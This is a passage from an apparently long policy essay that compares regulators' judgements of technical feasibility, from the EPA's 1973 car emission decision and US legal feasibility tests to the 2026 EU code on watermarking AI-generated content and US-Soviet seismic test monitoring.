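The difference between the two groups of Fords shows the risk of relying on the best result. Even within one company, success with one system was weak evidence that another would succeed.

### Why the EPA gave the extra year

Ruckelshaus granted the suspension on 11 April 1973. In the text printed by the U.S. Senate Committee on Public Works, he divided the question of available technology into three parts. Enough models to satisfy basic demand had to pass certification, in which the EPA tests prototypes. The makers had to be able to mass-produce those models, and the pollution controls had to work acceptably once ordinary drivers had the cars.

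For the first question, Ruckelshaus's staff estimated what share of each company's sales would pass, working separately for each engine family. They ran 250,000 simulated tests to allow for random variation between cars and between tests. The percentages are cautious minimums, and Ruckelshaus put the odds at 20 to one that a vehicle would do better than predicted.

| Company | Share of sales that could meet the 1975 limits |
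|---|---|
| General Motors | at least 93% |
| Ford | 55% |
| American Motors | 26% |
| International Harvester | 26% |
| Chrysler | none |
| Whole industry | at least 66% |

Ruckelshaus did not consider 66% enough to satisfy basic demand. He thought the technology was probably good enough for certification, but saw a significant risk that he was wrong. If the law had required only that some large manufacturer be able to comply, GM's figure would have been nearly decisive. Chrysler alone could have blocked the limits if every manufacturer had to be able to comply.

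Ruckelshaus decided the case on the second question, mass production. Fitting converters to every conventional car would take more than ten million of them, and neither the car makers nor the catalyst companies had significant experience of making or handling this type in bulk. To be ready for 1975, companies had ordered tools and begun building plants before they had a final design. They had also dropped their usual practice of trying a new part on some models first. A shortage of parts or a fault on the assembly line could stop production everywhere at once. Ruckelshaus found that mass production was feasible, but that requiring converters on every car in the first year carried "a significant risk of economic dislocation".

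He said he might well have discounted the car makers' warnings if they had been the only ones, since the car makers had an interest in making the prospects look bad. But a company that made containers for the catalysts repeated the warnings in the strongest terms, and a second supplier agreed less emphatically, though both stood to lose money from a delay. The other suppliers were more confident about their own factories, but none denied that the process as a whole might run into trouble.

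The difficulty was installing the controls everywhere within about 15 months, not paying for them. Ruckelshaus expected the controls on a 1975 car to cost about $160 more than those on a 1973 model, with the catalyst accounting for about $57. A year earlier, the Academy had estimated about $214. The controls were therefore technically feasible, and economically feasible in the ordinary sense that buyers could pay for them. But a short deadline can undermine both kinds of feasibility. A method that works may not be available in sufficient quantity, and a shortage of a cheap part may become very expensive if it stops an assembly line.

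Much of AI safety is software, which a company can copy without building a factory, so a filter could spread through an industry faster than a catalytic converter could. Outside review, like converter production, is harder to expand quickly. A law that required it of every developer in the same year could exhaust the supply of qualified reviewers.

### California first

Ruckelshaus set two temporary standards rather than simply suspending the limits and letting the companies spend another year on tests. He judged the California standard strict enough to require a converter on every car, while makers could meet the national standard on most models by modifying their engines.

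| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled cars | 8.7 | 87 |
| National limit, 1974 | 3.0 | 28 |
| Temporary national limit, 1975 | 1.5 | 15 |
| Temporary limit in California, 1975 | 0.9 | 9.0 |
| Limit set by the 1970 Act | 0.41 | 3.4 |

California accounted for about a tenth of national sales. It already had its own emission rules and officials to enforce them, and Ford and GM had themselves proposed starting there. Every manufacturer that sold in the state would have to produce converters in quantity, but would put only part of its output at risk if they failed.

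He had considered a single national limit, strict enough to force converters onto some cars. He rejected it because the companies with the best engines might have needed few converters or none, while those furthest behind had to fit them to almost every car. The least capable companies would have borne most of the cost and gained most of the experience. Requiring converters in one state would let him see whether each company could produce them, which he could not learn from Honda's cars or GM's test fleet.

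The decision was less satisfactory on the question of effort. Chrysler, the company with no qualifying sales, had spent between a sixth and a tenth as much on emission control as Ford or GM in each of the previous three years, and about a third as much per dollar of sales. In September 1972 it passed over the supplier whose catalysts had given its best results and chose another whose product of that type it had never tested on a vehicle. Ruckelshaus concluded that price, which differed by about $5 a car, had been a dominant influence.

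He nevertheless found, "with serious reservations", that Chrysler had met the good-faith condition. A finding against it could have closed the company in 1975 and punished workers who had no part in its decisions. He also criticised all the applicants for being slow to explore other engines. If they had started early in 1971, he wrote, large numbers of 1975 cars could probably have met the limits, though he admitted he had the benefit of hindsight.

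So the industry was partly responsible for its own inability to meet the limit. When a test depends on what most of an industry can do by a deadline, companies have a reason to move slowly together. Congress had included the good-faith condition to prevent this, but the penalty was so severe that the EPA was reluctant to impose it. A smaller penalty, such as a fee for each car that exceeded the limit, might have been more credible.

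### What happened to the limits

The court had described the 1976 deadline as absolute, but it was postponed three times. Congress extended the temporary limits in 1974, during the energy crisis, and the EPA granted a further year's delay in 1975, partly because it feared that converters would emit sulphuric acid. In 1977 Congress moved the original hydrocarbon limit to the 1980 model year and the carbon monoxide limit to 1981. Energy policy and the concern about sulphuric acid also contributed to these delays, so the delays don't show that the carmakers had been right about 1975.

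Converters came into wide use before the limits took effect. According to Honda, its competitors' 1975 cars had them, and their drivers sometimes struggled to find the unleaded petrol they needed. Honda's Civic CVCC, which needed no converter, won EPA certification in November 1974, nearly two years after the tests in Ann Arbor. It came first in the EPA's fuel economy ratings for four years running.

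Electronic fuel injection and a more advanced converter, which also dealt with nitrogen oxides, later replaced the CVCC. The industry therefore met the limit by a different method from the one that had first shown it could be met. This was possible because Congress had limited the amount of pollution and let companies choose the method. If Congress had required Honda's engine, the law would have mandated a design that most manufacturers could not have produced for years.

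### Three legal tests

American laws differ on whose ability to meet a standard counts, so they also differ on how much one producer's success can prove. A law that says only "feasible", as the EU's AI Act does about marking AI-generated content, leaves regulators and courts more to decide on both points.

A single success matters most under section 112 of the Clean Air Act, which Congress rewrote in 1990 to control hazardous air pollutants such as mercury and benzene. The limit for a new plant must be at least as strict as the control "achieved in practice by the best controlled similar source". One plant can therefore set the minimum for every similar plant built later, and the EPA may not weaken that minimum because of cost. An opponent can still argue that the plant is not similar, or that a few good readings do not show what it achieves over time.

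Congress set a less strict floor for existing plants, the average achieved by the best-performing 12%, or by the best five where a category has fewer than 30 plants. This is reasonable because someone designing a new plant can choose the right equipment from the start, while the owner of an old one may have to tear equipment out.

Section 111 of the same Act governs ordinary air pollutants from new plants. Its limits must reflect the best system of emission reduction that the EPA finds has been "adequately demonstrated", taking cost into account. In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a few months after the car case, the same appeals court held that the EPA could consider what new plants would be able to do. It could even extrapolate from existing results if it explained its reasoning and answered its critics. But the court sent the cement standards back because the EPA had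 not properly answered criticism of the tests behind them.

The court went further in *National Lime Association v. EPA* (1980), a dispute over dust from lime kilns. The EPA had test results from plants that met its limit, but it had not shown that those plants were representative of the industry. Kilns differ in ways, such as the limestone they heat, that affect how much dust they produce and how easy it is to capture. The agency had to identify the differences that mattered and show that kilns across that range could meet the limit. Under this test, a regulator can start with results from one plant, but it has to show that they apply to the others. The limit does not have to be routine in the industry already.

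The Occupational Safety and Health Act requires the government to protect workers from toxic substances "to the extent feasible". In *United Steelworkers v. Marshall* (1980), a challenge to a limit on lead in workplace air, the court said that the agency setting the limit must show a reasonable possibility that the typical firm can meet it in most of its operations. The agency may set a limit that only the most advanced plants have met, and only some of the time, if it has good evidence that other plants can meet it too.

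The court treated economic feasibility separately. The agency has to estimate the costs and show that they probably won't threaten the industry's existence or competitive structure, but it doesn't have to keep every weak company in business. The judges applied this test industry by industry, upholding the lead limit for some, including battery making, and asking for more evidence on many others.

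### Automatic emergency braking

A more recent car rule raised the same problem. In April 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a standard for automatic emergency braking, in which a car brakes by itself when the driver fails to. As issued, the standard applied to nearly all new cars and light trucks from September 2029. Cars would have to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 miles per hour and detect pedestrians in daylight and in the dark.

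The technology was common by then, because 20 manufacturers had promised in 2016 to make it standard. The dispute was about how well it had to perform. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the industry's main trade group, objected that only one of the vehicles NHTSA had tested met the stopping requirements. It also said cars would have to brake earlier than drivers expect, which could lead to rear-end collisions. The group asked NHTSA to reconsider, but NHTSA kept the main requirements, and the group went to court in January 2025.

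The law requires NHTSA's standards to be "practicable", which covers both technical and economic feasibility. If the one passing vehicle was an ordinary model on sale, it is somewhat better evidence than Honda's prototypes were, because a manufacturer had already mass-produced it. But it can't show that a heavy pickup can stop as well. NHTSA's strongest point is that it allowed five years, compared with about 15 months in 1973. The collision objection is about whether the rule would make roads safer, which is the fifth premise, so a car that passes the test does not answer it.

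### Ten firms under each test

Suppose ten firms each run one plant that gives off a harmful dust, and a regulator is considering a limit of 10 units. Firm A meets it today. Firms A, B and C use a clean raw material, and the other seven use a dirty one that makes the dust harder to catch. Before any new costs, each firm's profit is 5% of sales.

| Firm | Market share | Raw material | Dust today | Cost of reaching 10, as a share of sales |
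|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | clean | 10 | already paid |
| B | 20% | clean | 20 | 1% |
| C | 16% | clean | 24 | 1% |
| D | 14% | dirty | 30 | 2% |
| E | 12% | dirty | 36 | 2% |
| F | 10% | dirty | 40 | 2% |
| G | 8% | dirty | 40 | 3% |
| H | 6% | dirty | 44 | 3% |
| I | 5% | dirty | 50 | 9% |
| J | 3% | dirty | 50 | 12% |

Under the "best controlled similar source" test, the floor for new plants is 10, the level A achieves, regardless of cost. A firm planning a new plant for dirty material would argue that A's plant is not similar to its own. If the regulator agreed and treated the two kinds of plant separately, the floor for new plants using dirty material would be 30, the level achieved by D, the best of that group. With all ten plants in one category, the floor for existing plants would be the average of the best five, (10 + 20 + 24 + 30 + 36) ÷ 5, or 24. Only A, B and C meet that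 today.

Under the "adequately demonstrated" test, A's record supports a limit of 10 for new plants that use clean material. Firms with 58% of the market use dirty material, and A's results are weak evidence of what those firms could achieve. The regulator could test A's equipment on dirty material, or explain from engineering data why it should work there. If the trials gave readings between 14 and 18, a limit of 10 for those plants would be hard to defend, but a limit of 18 might be defensible. The only relevant cost is that of building new plants, so the expense of refitting I and J would not count.

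For the workplace test, suppose the same figures describe dust in the air that workers breathe. The typical firm is now one like D, E or F. The regulator needs good evidence that such a firm could reach 10 in most of its operations, and A's success is useful evidence only if the equipment can be adapted to dirty material. If it can, the costs look bearable, because firms with 92% of the market would pay at most 3% of sales, out of a profit of 5%. I and J would lose money and might close, but eight competitors would remain, so the limit would probably stand. It would be at risk if B, C and D faced costs of 9%, because they supply half the market.

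All of this assumes the firms have time to install the equipment. If the limit took effect tomorrow, only A could legally operate, and A supplies 6% of the market.

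## Watermarking and the European code on AI-generated content

A company can find watermarking easy for some of its products and close to impossible for others. Google can hide a mark in a generated photograph for software to detect later, but nobody can do that reliably with a three-word chatbot reply. This is partial feasibility, where developers have carried out a practice for some content under some conditions, and somebody has to decide how much more the law should require.

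European negotiators faced that decision between late 2025 and June 2026, when they wrote a code of practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content. This code, which is separate from the EU's code for general-purpose AI models, is meant to help people find out whether a picture, recording or text came from an AI system. That should make fraud and impersonation harder.

### What Article 50(2) requires

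Article 50(2) of the AI Act applies to companies that put systems generating audio, images, video or text on the European market. These providers must mark their systems' output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable.

*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) treats a method as effective if people can get the result of a check and understand it. A reliable method makes few errors in telling marked from unmarked content, and a robust one still works after someone crops, compresses or otherwise changes the content. An interoperable method lets people detect marks across different companies' systems.

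The Act requires providers to achieve these qualities only "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account the limits of each type of content, the cost, and the "generally acknowledged state of the art".

Because of that last phrase, the duty can grow without a new vote. In 2026, a company might truthfully tell a regulator that nobody can reliably watermark a 100-word message. If someone publishes a method in 2027 and other companies adopt it, the company loses that defence, and the demonstration has in effect created a duty. The words "generally acknowledged" slow this down. One laboratory's unconfirmed result would hardly be enough, whereas under American clean-air law the best single plant can set the standard.

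Read literally, the feasibility clause limits only how good the marking has to be. The sentence that requires marking has no such exception. BSA, a trade group for software companies, wanted a broader exception and asked the drafters to impose obligations only where they were "technically feasible".

### How the marks work

Signed metadata is a record attached to a file. The leading standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group of technology and media companies. When a system generates an image, its software writes a record stating that AI made the image and calculates a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the image. The company that runs the system signs the record and the hash with a secret key. Anyone can then check the signature with the matching public key, recalculate the hash and compare it with the signed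 one. If the signature is valid and the hashes match, the record came from the holder of the secret key and nobody has changed the image since it was signed.

This is ordinary cryptography, and false alarms are very rare. Its weakness is that the record is attached to the picture rather than part of it, so a screenshot copies the pixels without the record. The new file contains no trace that a record existed.

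An image watermark is a pattern in the pixels. One program makes changes across the picture that are too small for people to see, and a second program looks for the pattern. Developers can train the two programs together on pictures they have cropped, compressed or recoloured, so that the detector can still find the pattern after such changes. Google's SynthID, introduced for images in 2023, works broadly like this. A watermark usually holds less information than metadata, and its detector gives a probability rather than the yes or no of a signature check.

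A text watermark has to influence the choice of words, because text has no pixels to adjust. A language model writes one token at a time, after giving each possible next token a probability. In 2023, John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published a simple way to watermark text by adjusting these probabilities. A secret key and the preceding token determine a random split of the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the model slightly raises the odds of the green ones. Readers don't notice because the split changes at every step. Someone with the key can recreate each split and count the green tokens.

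Suppose the split is half and half and a text has 200 tokens. Unmarked text should contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation (the usual spread around that figure) of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7. If the detector counts 130 green tokens, that is 4.2 standard deviations above the expected number. Only about one in 70,000 unmarked texts would score that high, so the detector can report a watermark with some confidence.

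The evidence weakens quickly as texts get shorter. In a 40-token message, the same 65% share is 26 green tokens, and about one unmarked message in 25 has at least that many. Editing also weakens the evidence. If someone revises the 200-token text so that only half its tokens still carry the bias, the expected count falls to 115, and about one unmarked text in 50 reaches that count. A university that checked 10,000 honest essays against that threshold would accuse about 200 students.

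Watermarking also requires more than one plausible next word. After "The capital of France is", one word has nearly all the probability, so favouring a green alternative would either change nothing or make the answer wrong. Watermarks are therefore weaker in factual answers and software code than in stories. SynthID's text version instead runs candidate words through several rounds of competition, scored with a secret key, but it also relies on a small bias that builds up over many tokens.

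### What the tests had shown

In the best-known test of a text watermark on real users, Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues at Google compared nearly 20 million marked and unmarked answers from the Gemini chatbot. They reported in *Nature* in October 2024 that they found no significant difference in how often users rated the two kinds of answer up or down. This is good evidence against the claim that a watermark must noticeably worsen a chatbot's answers. But users' ratings can't show whether a detector would still find the watermark after someone had edited the answer.

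The Maryland researchers tested that on their own method in a second paper in 2023, by having people paraphrase watermarked passages. Their detector needed about 800 tokens on average to find the mark, with a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000. Many essays are that long, but most emails are shorter. The result is also old for this field and may not hold for newer watermarks.

Signed metadata can fail to inform viewers even if nobody edits the file, because platforms may discard it or not display it. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded a video from OpenAI's Sora, with its C2PA record attached, to eight social platforms. Only YouTube gave viewers any sign that it was artificial.

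### The first draft

Six independent experts led the drafting of the code, according to the European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The computer scientist Kalina Bontcheva chaired the group on marking, whose first proposals went well beyond what anyone had demonstrated.

In *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (December 2025), Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues asked for several layers of marking. Files that could hold metadata would carry a signed record, and all content would carry a hidden watermark. Where these fell short, companies would also keep logs or fingerprints, which are compact descriptions of a picture or sound that let software recognise it later. For text, which often can't carry metadata, companies would offer a signed certificate of origin.

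Signatories would also have to record every step in the making of a piece of content, including what people did to it, where the technology allowed. They would have to offer a visible label that was on by default. Companies that supplied models to others would have to build marking into the models and provide forensic detectors, which try to recognise AI content that carries no mark.

Bontcheva and her colleagues proposed requiring developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to train a watermark into the model itself. They proposed this even though they conceded in the draft's glossary that the security of such a mark is "inherently limited", because anyone who downloads the model also receives the watermarking key, at least implicitly.

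They acknowledged other gaps and asked for feasible ways to mark software code and very short texts, which a mark could make much less useful. They were also unsure whether their measures would work for AI agents, games, virtual reality and voice assistants, or how companies could build a shared detector. Anyone with a working system could submit it as evidence in response to these questions.

### The objections and the second draft

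Industry had started to object before the draft appeared. A week earlier, the trade group CCIA Europe held a discussion in Brussels, which it summarised in *AI Act’s Transparency Code Risks User Fatigue and Technical Deadlock, Roundtable Concludes* (2025).

Google later complained, in a response now in the German parliament's lobby register, that the first draft had introduced requirements with no basis in the Act, that many of them were disproportionate, and that the whole approach was too inflexible. Only the complaint about inflexibility is close to a claim of infeasibility. Google has less reason than most to call watermarking impossible, since it sells products that use it.

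A joint industry paper on BSA's website called the combination of several marking techniques "technically premature given the immaturity of text watermarking". This objection has merit for text, but many images and videos can already carry both metadata and a watermark.

*Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), published in March 2026, reduced the number of mandatory layers to two: signed metadata and a hidden watermark. Logs, fingerprints, forensic detectors, the record of every step, the visible label and the certificate for text became optional. The draft also dropped the watermark for open-weight models as a separate requirement and exempted very short text from watermarking if the mark would be too unreliable.

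They also added that images, audio and video would need a second watermark that anyone could read, to show which company's detector to use. The drafters admitted that this public mark could not "provide security guarantees", but it would help when a file had lost its metadata.

The second draft also shows how a regulator can lower a requirement without dropping it. A company that streams live video has to insert its watermark in real time, so the drafters would judge it by the best real-time watermarking, not by what is possible with a finished film. But they warned that companies could not use such practical constraints to avoid marking altogether. The final code keeps the allowance for these constraints but omits the warning.

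The disagreements continued into the last round of talks. CADE's *EU AI transparency code enters final drafting stage* describes industry, civil society and researchers as divided over how strict the rules on disclosure and detection should be. Piracy Monitor's *EC AI Office* reports that smaller companies raised concerns about economic feasibility, warning that large platforms could absorb the cost of complex marking and detection more easily than they could.

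### The final code

The Commission published the final code on 10 June 2026. Its basic rule is to use at least two layers of marking, because the drafters found that no single technique yet provides all four qualities. Metadata is firm evidence that content is AI-generated but is easily lost, while a watermark stays with the content but is less certain evidence. The code therefore assesses the layers together and does not require each technique to have all four qualities.

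What a signatory must do depends on the content:

| Content | Signed metadata | Hidden watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Images, audio and video | required | required |
| Text in a file such as a PDF, over 200 tokens | required | required |
| Text in a file such as a PDF, under 200 tokens | required | not required |
| Free-form text, over 200 tokens | not required | required |
| Free-form text, under 200 tokens | not required | not required |

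Free-form text, such as a chatbot's reply on a screen, has no file structure to hold metadata, so the watermark is the only layer. The drafters set the threshold at 200 tokens, or about 150 English words, because they judged that current techniques can watermark text of that length "with at least a basic level of reliability". They expect the threshold to fall as methods improve.

A chatbot can therefore send a convincing 100-word message with no mark. This is surprising on a literal reading of Article 50(2), since the feasibility clause limits only how good the marking must be. The drafters may have thought that a mark nobody could reliably detect would fail the Act's requirement that the text be detectable anyway.

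The drafters also accepted that the watermark on longer text may be less reliable than other marks. Companies are therefore allowed to restrict the detector for free-form text to verified experts with a legitimate need, including regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers. As the example of the 10,000 essays shows, a weak detector can do harm if anyone can use it to accuse people. The restriction has to end once more reliable detectors have become the state of the art, so the duty to lift it also depends on a future demonstration.

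The other exception covers physical products that generate content in a closed environment and are "mainly instructive in nature". One layer is enough if technical measures stop the content from leaving the product. The reason differs from the one for text. A second layer would add cost and have little effect on what the public sees, but nobody claimed it was impossible.

For everything else, the durability requirements are broad. Signatories must make their marks withstand ordinary processing such as compression, cropping, screenshots, changes of file format, and even printing and scanning. Marks on text must withstand paraphrasing and translation into another language and back. These requirements apply only to the extent technically feasible, and the drafters set no maximum error rate. Until there are recognised benchmarks, each company tests against its own benchmarks and industry best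 practice, so two signatories could comply with very different results.

Bontcheva and colleagues explain that forensic detection stayed optional because it was not "mature enough" to meet the Act's requirements. A company may replace the two layers with another method, possibly a single one, if it can prove that the method performs at least as well. A company that proves this gets some relief from the standard rule, whereas an improvement in short-text watermarking would add to everyone's duties.

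### Making the detectors work together

Interoperability was the quality with the least evidence behind it. Each watermark generally needs its own detector. A journalist with a suspicious photograph of unknown origin might have to submit it to every AI company, because a negative result from one would not rule out the others.

The drafters dealt with this in phases. Metadata already had established standards, so signatories must use those standards from the start. For watermarks, they must first publish information on how to use their detectors, then have a working solution by 2 February 2027. This solution can be a standard connection that sends a query to the right detector, a readable signpost in the content, a detector that a group of companies shares, or another method that works comparably well.

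The signpost is what remains of the second draft's public watermark. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that the final version makes it optional but strengthens the obligation to achieve interoperability by some means. The drafters thus required a result without prescribing the method, as Congress had done with car emissions.

The February deadline is somewhat technology-forcing, because the drafters set it about eight months away even though they wrote that standards and best practices for making watermarks work together did not yet exist. After that, signatories have to adopt new standards as they emerge, where feasible and needed, without agreeing to each one separately.

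### What the demonstrations did in the talks

The marking rules in the final code do not mention SynthID, C2PA or any company's test, so nobody can trace a clause to a particular demonstration from the text alone. The drafters did, however, record some of their reasons.

In the second draft, Bontcheva and colleagues justified the two layers partly by "practical experience" and "international scientific reports". The European Commission says it also commissioned expert studies, and lists them among the materials the drafters considered. The drafters' judgement of what existing techniques could do also decided the details of several rules. They required standard metadata immediately because standards existed, set the text threshold at 200 tokens because techniques worked at about that length, and left forensic detection optional because it did not work well enough. Technical feasibility therefore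 had a documented influence on the code, though this influence came from the state of the field as a whole and not from one company's success.

The similarity between the code and what leading companies do is much weaker evidence. Google and OpenAI both use C2PA metadata together with SynthID watermarks, the same pair of techniques that the code requires. Their practice may have persuaded the drafters. But the drafters and the engineers could also have chosen the pair independently, because anyone who studies metadata soon sees that it needs a backup.

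Most of the demands that disappeared after the first draft were dropped on legal grounds, not because they were infeasible. The chairs explained that they had made elements "going beyond the scope of the AI Act" voluntary. The duties on model developers are the clearest case. Slaughter and May (2026), another law firm, notes that Article 50 imposes duties only on AI systems, not on the models inside them. Even a perfect watermark built into a model would not have saved these duties, because the objection was to the drafters' legal authority.

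A change in the text may also reflect lobbying. Google complained about a lack of legal basis, and the drafters then removed measures on that ground. But hundreds of participants had sent comments, and Google had described the Act accurately, so the sequence alone doesn't show whose argument succeeded.

### Who signed

According to the European Commission (2026), 103 organisations had signed the code's section on marking by 18 November 2026, and 266 had signed at least one of the code's two sections. The signatories of the marking section include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

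The count of 103 signatories overstates how many AI developers think they can comply, because companies that sell marking tools may also sign, and the list includes Lufthansa and the provincial council of Barcelona. A signature is only a promise. It shows that a company expects to be able to meet the rules, or at least thinks signing is the safer option. The company demonstrates feasibility only once it has marked its content and others can check the result.

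Amazon, Apple and xAI are not on the list. That doesn't mean they refused, because the code remains open for signature and a company may comply with the Act in another way. But companies that do so have to show that their own measures are adequate, and different national authorities will assess each case separately, which gives even a reluctant company a reason to sign.

Google signed the code with reservations. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Karen Massin (2026), who heads the company's government affairs work with the EU institutions, cited C2PA and SynthID as work it was already doing. Even so, she worried about more regulation while "technical solutions are still evolving", and about people seeing so many labels that the labels would stop being useful.

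Massin names OpenAI, Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao and NVIDIA as partners in spreading SynthID. OpenAI is the best example for the second premise, that others can adopt the practice, because it competes directly with Google and builds its own models. Bristows' *The European Commission's Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that OpenAI combines C2PA metadata with Google's watermark and offers a public tool for checking content. Adopting a watermark does not require companies to convert factories, unlike adopting Honda's engine.

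OpenAI is nevertheless one of the richest AI companies, so its example shows little about what a start-up could afford. A small company may also find it harder to depend on a rival's technology, especially if the rival could change the terms. The code helps somewhat by letting companies rely on marking tools from others. It also lets companies with fewer than a million monthly users charge heavy users for detection if the detector is expensive to run. But successfully adopting another company's tool for one kind of content doesn't show that the same approach will work for another. For example, a company that adopts SynthID would still have difficulty watermarking a 40-token message because the text is so short.

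### The first months under the rule

The marking duty in Article 50(2) began to apply on 2 August 2026, but only to systems that came onto the market from that date. Lawmakers gave older systems until 2 December in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act. As a result, there is little enforcement experience to show how authorities will interpret "technically feasible" when a company relies on it.

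The Commission's AI Office, which oversees the code, will review it at least every two years. Any company or laboratory that can reliably watermark short texts by the next review will have a strong case for lowering the 200-token threshold, provided others can confirm the result.

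## Who ran the demonstration and who checked it

The third premise is that negotiators can trust the report of a demonstration, which depends partly on who carried it out and whether anyone else could check it. In 1973 Ruckelshaus took the car makers' warnings about mass production more seriously because a supplier who stood to lose money from a delay had repeated them. Negotiators have to make the same kind of judgement about claims that something is feasible.

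Often a company reports on itself, as Anthropic (2026) did when it wrote that its stricter safeguards "did prove feasible". The company knows its own systems better than anyone, but it also decides what to measure and publish, so a sceptical negotiator may wonder how many failed attempts it left unreported.

Outsiders can carry out the practice without the company, as they did with the Common Pile. The sceptic then no longer has to worry that the company chose which results to report. She can still doubt that the result would hold for the company's own products, which the outsiders usually can't examine. She may also suspect that the outsiders are campaigners who wanted a particular answer.

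When opposing parties run a demonstration together, each has a reason to catch the other cheating, and neither can easily dismiss the result later. But they may not really be opposed on the point at issue. Two companies that compete for customers, for example, may both benefit if a regulator concludes that the industry can supervise itself.

A government can also run or commission the demonstration. It can pay for a larger test than most outsiders could afford, and it doesn't sell the product. But a government that has already promised a policy has an interest in finding that the policy can work. If participation is voluntary, the weakest companies will probably stay away.

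### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

In the early 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union were still testing nuclear weapons underground. A 1963 treaty had banned tests everywhere else, but the two sides could not agree on how to check for hidden explosions. According to *Citizen Scientist* (von Hippel and Kurokawa, 2019), President Kennedy insisted on at least five or six inspections on Soviet soil each year, while Khrushchev would accept no more than two or three.

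In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States did not ratify it for 16 years. American officials accused the Soviets of exceeding the limit, and seismologists could not tell from outside the country whether they had. Cochran (1990) explains in *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols* that estimates in 1974 were uncertain by a factor of two. A reading of 150 kilotons meant the true figure was probably between 75 and 300.

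Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the Americans to do the same. The Reagan administration declined, and its officials suggested that the Soviets might be cheating with small explosions. That October, Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, told the American physicist Frank von Hippel that the Soviet Union might let a foreign group set up seismometers around its main test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) calls this an "astonishing reversal" of Soviet secrecy.

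Finding a foreign group was difficult. An international association of parliamentarians could not take part unless the United States joined the moratorium, and the Reagan administration would not let the US Geological Survey participate. That left the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group founded by lawyers, which recruited seismologists from universities.

NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences signed an agreement on 28 May 1986 to put three monitoring stations around each country's main test site. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) states that the project aimed to show that "verification is not an obstacle" to a moratorium or ban. NRDC expected to spend $2.4 million in the first year and had quickly raised the first million from American foundations.

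The American team reached Kazakhstan on 9 July, before Gorbachev had secured his colleagues' approval. According to von Hippel and Kurokawa, hardliners in the Politburo, the top Soviet decision-making body, strongly opposed letting foreigners in. Gorbachev then suggested dropping the project, by their account. Velikhov later told von Hippel that he had replied, "Sorry, boss, they're already there."

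The project was private, but it needed help from both governments. Thomas Cochran, who ran the project for the NRDC, told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that the US government had approved an export licence for the equipment in record time but neither endorsed nor opposed the work.

### What the stations measured

The three stations, at Karkaralinsk, Bayanaul and Karasu, formed a triangle 200 to 300 kilometres from the test site. American and Soviet scientists staffed them together. The Americans could choose where to put their instruments but could not enter the test site. Within weeks the portable equipment had recorded several earthquakes and an American nuclear test in Nevada on 17 July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Test Monitor Finds Going Smooth in Soviet Union*.

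In 1987 the team replaced this equipment with more sensitive seismometers in boreholes about 100 metres deep, where there was less background noise. The new instruments also recorded higher frequencies, which help distinguish explosions from earthquakes because explosions produce relatively more high-frequency vibration.

The two teams then tested the network by firing three large chemical charges in the first week of September 1987, as Cochran describes in *The US National Resources Defense Council/Soviet Academy of Sciences Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (1989). A Russian history, Amramina and Pilipenko's *The Soviet-American Project for Monitoring Underground Nuclear Tests* (2018), puts the charges at 10 and 20 tonnes and reports that the stations recorded all of them clearly. It concludes that three stations at that distance could reliably detect an explosion of about 0.01 kilotons,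 one 15,000th of the treaty limit. The scientists could locate explosions to within three to five kilometres.

The measurements were also relevant to the accusations of cheating, because they showed that anyone who judged Soviet tests by the Nevada scale would overestimate their size. Seismic waves lose less energy in the hard rock of Kazakhstan than in Nevada, so at the same distance a bomb at the Soviet site produced waves more than twice as large as those from an equally powerful bomb at the American site.

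These results were limited because both teams knew when and where the charges would go off, and the September explosions did not imitate an attempt at concealment. A cheating government would try to hide its test, for example by exploding the bomb in a large cavity, which muffles the signal. Earlier American and Soviet experiments had reduced the signal this way by factors of about 60 and 30 respectively, less than theorists had predicted but still a lot.

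A more serious limit was that the stations operated only when the Soviet government allowed it. Before resuming testing in February 1987, the Soviets ordered the Americans to switch off their equipment for at least three days (Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Apparently Ready to Resume Nuclear Tests*). An NRDC lawyer said in April that they had done the same before every test that year (Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Atomic Test Expected Soon*). The stations could therefore help confirm that the Soviets were not testing, but they did not measure the tests when those resumed, so a treaty would have had to end Soviet control over when they ran.

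The Americans also restricted access. In late 1986 the Reagan administration would let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed sites near the Nevada test site only if they agreed to watch a nuclear test and a demonstration of the administration's preferred measuring method. The Soviets refused and had to choose locations from documents. The Nevada network did not begin operating until early 1988.

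Amramina and Pilipenko interviewed scientists who had taken part and found that specialists had already known most of the seismological results. In 1979, for example, a Norwegian array had detected a half-kiloton Soviet test despite the vibrations of a distant earthquake. Most people were more surprised that Moscow gave permission. Negotiators had assumed for decades that it would never let foreigners place instruments near its test site, and a single agreement proved them wrong. But the party that grants access can withdraw it, whereas a detection method that has worked once will keep working.

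### The official experiment of 1988

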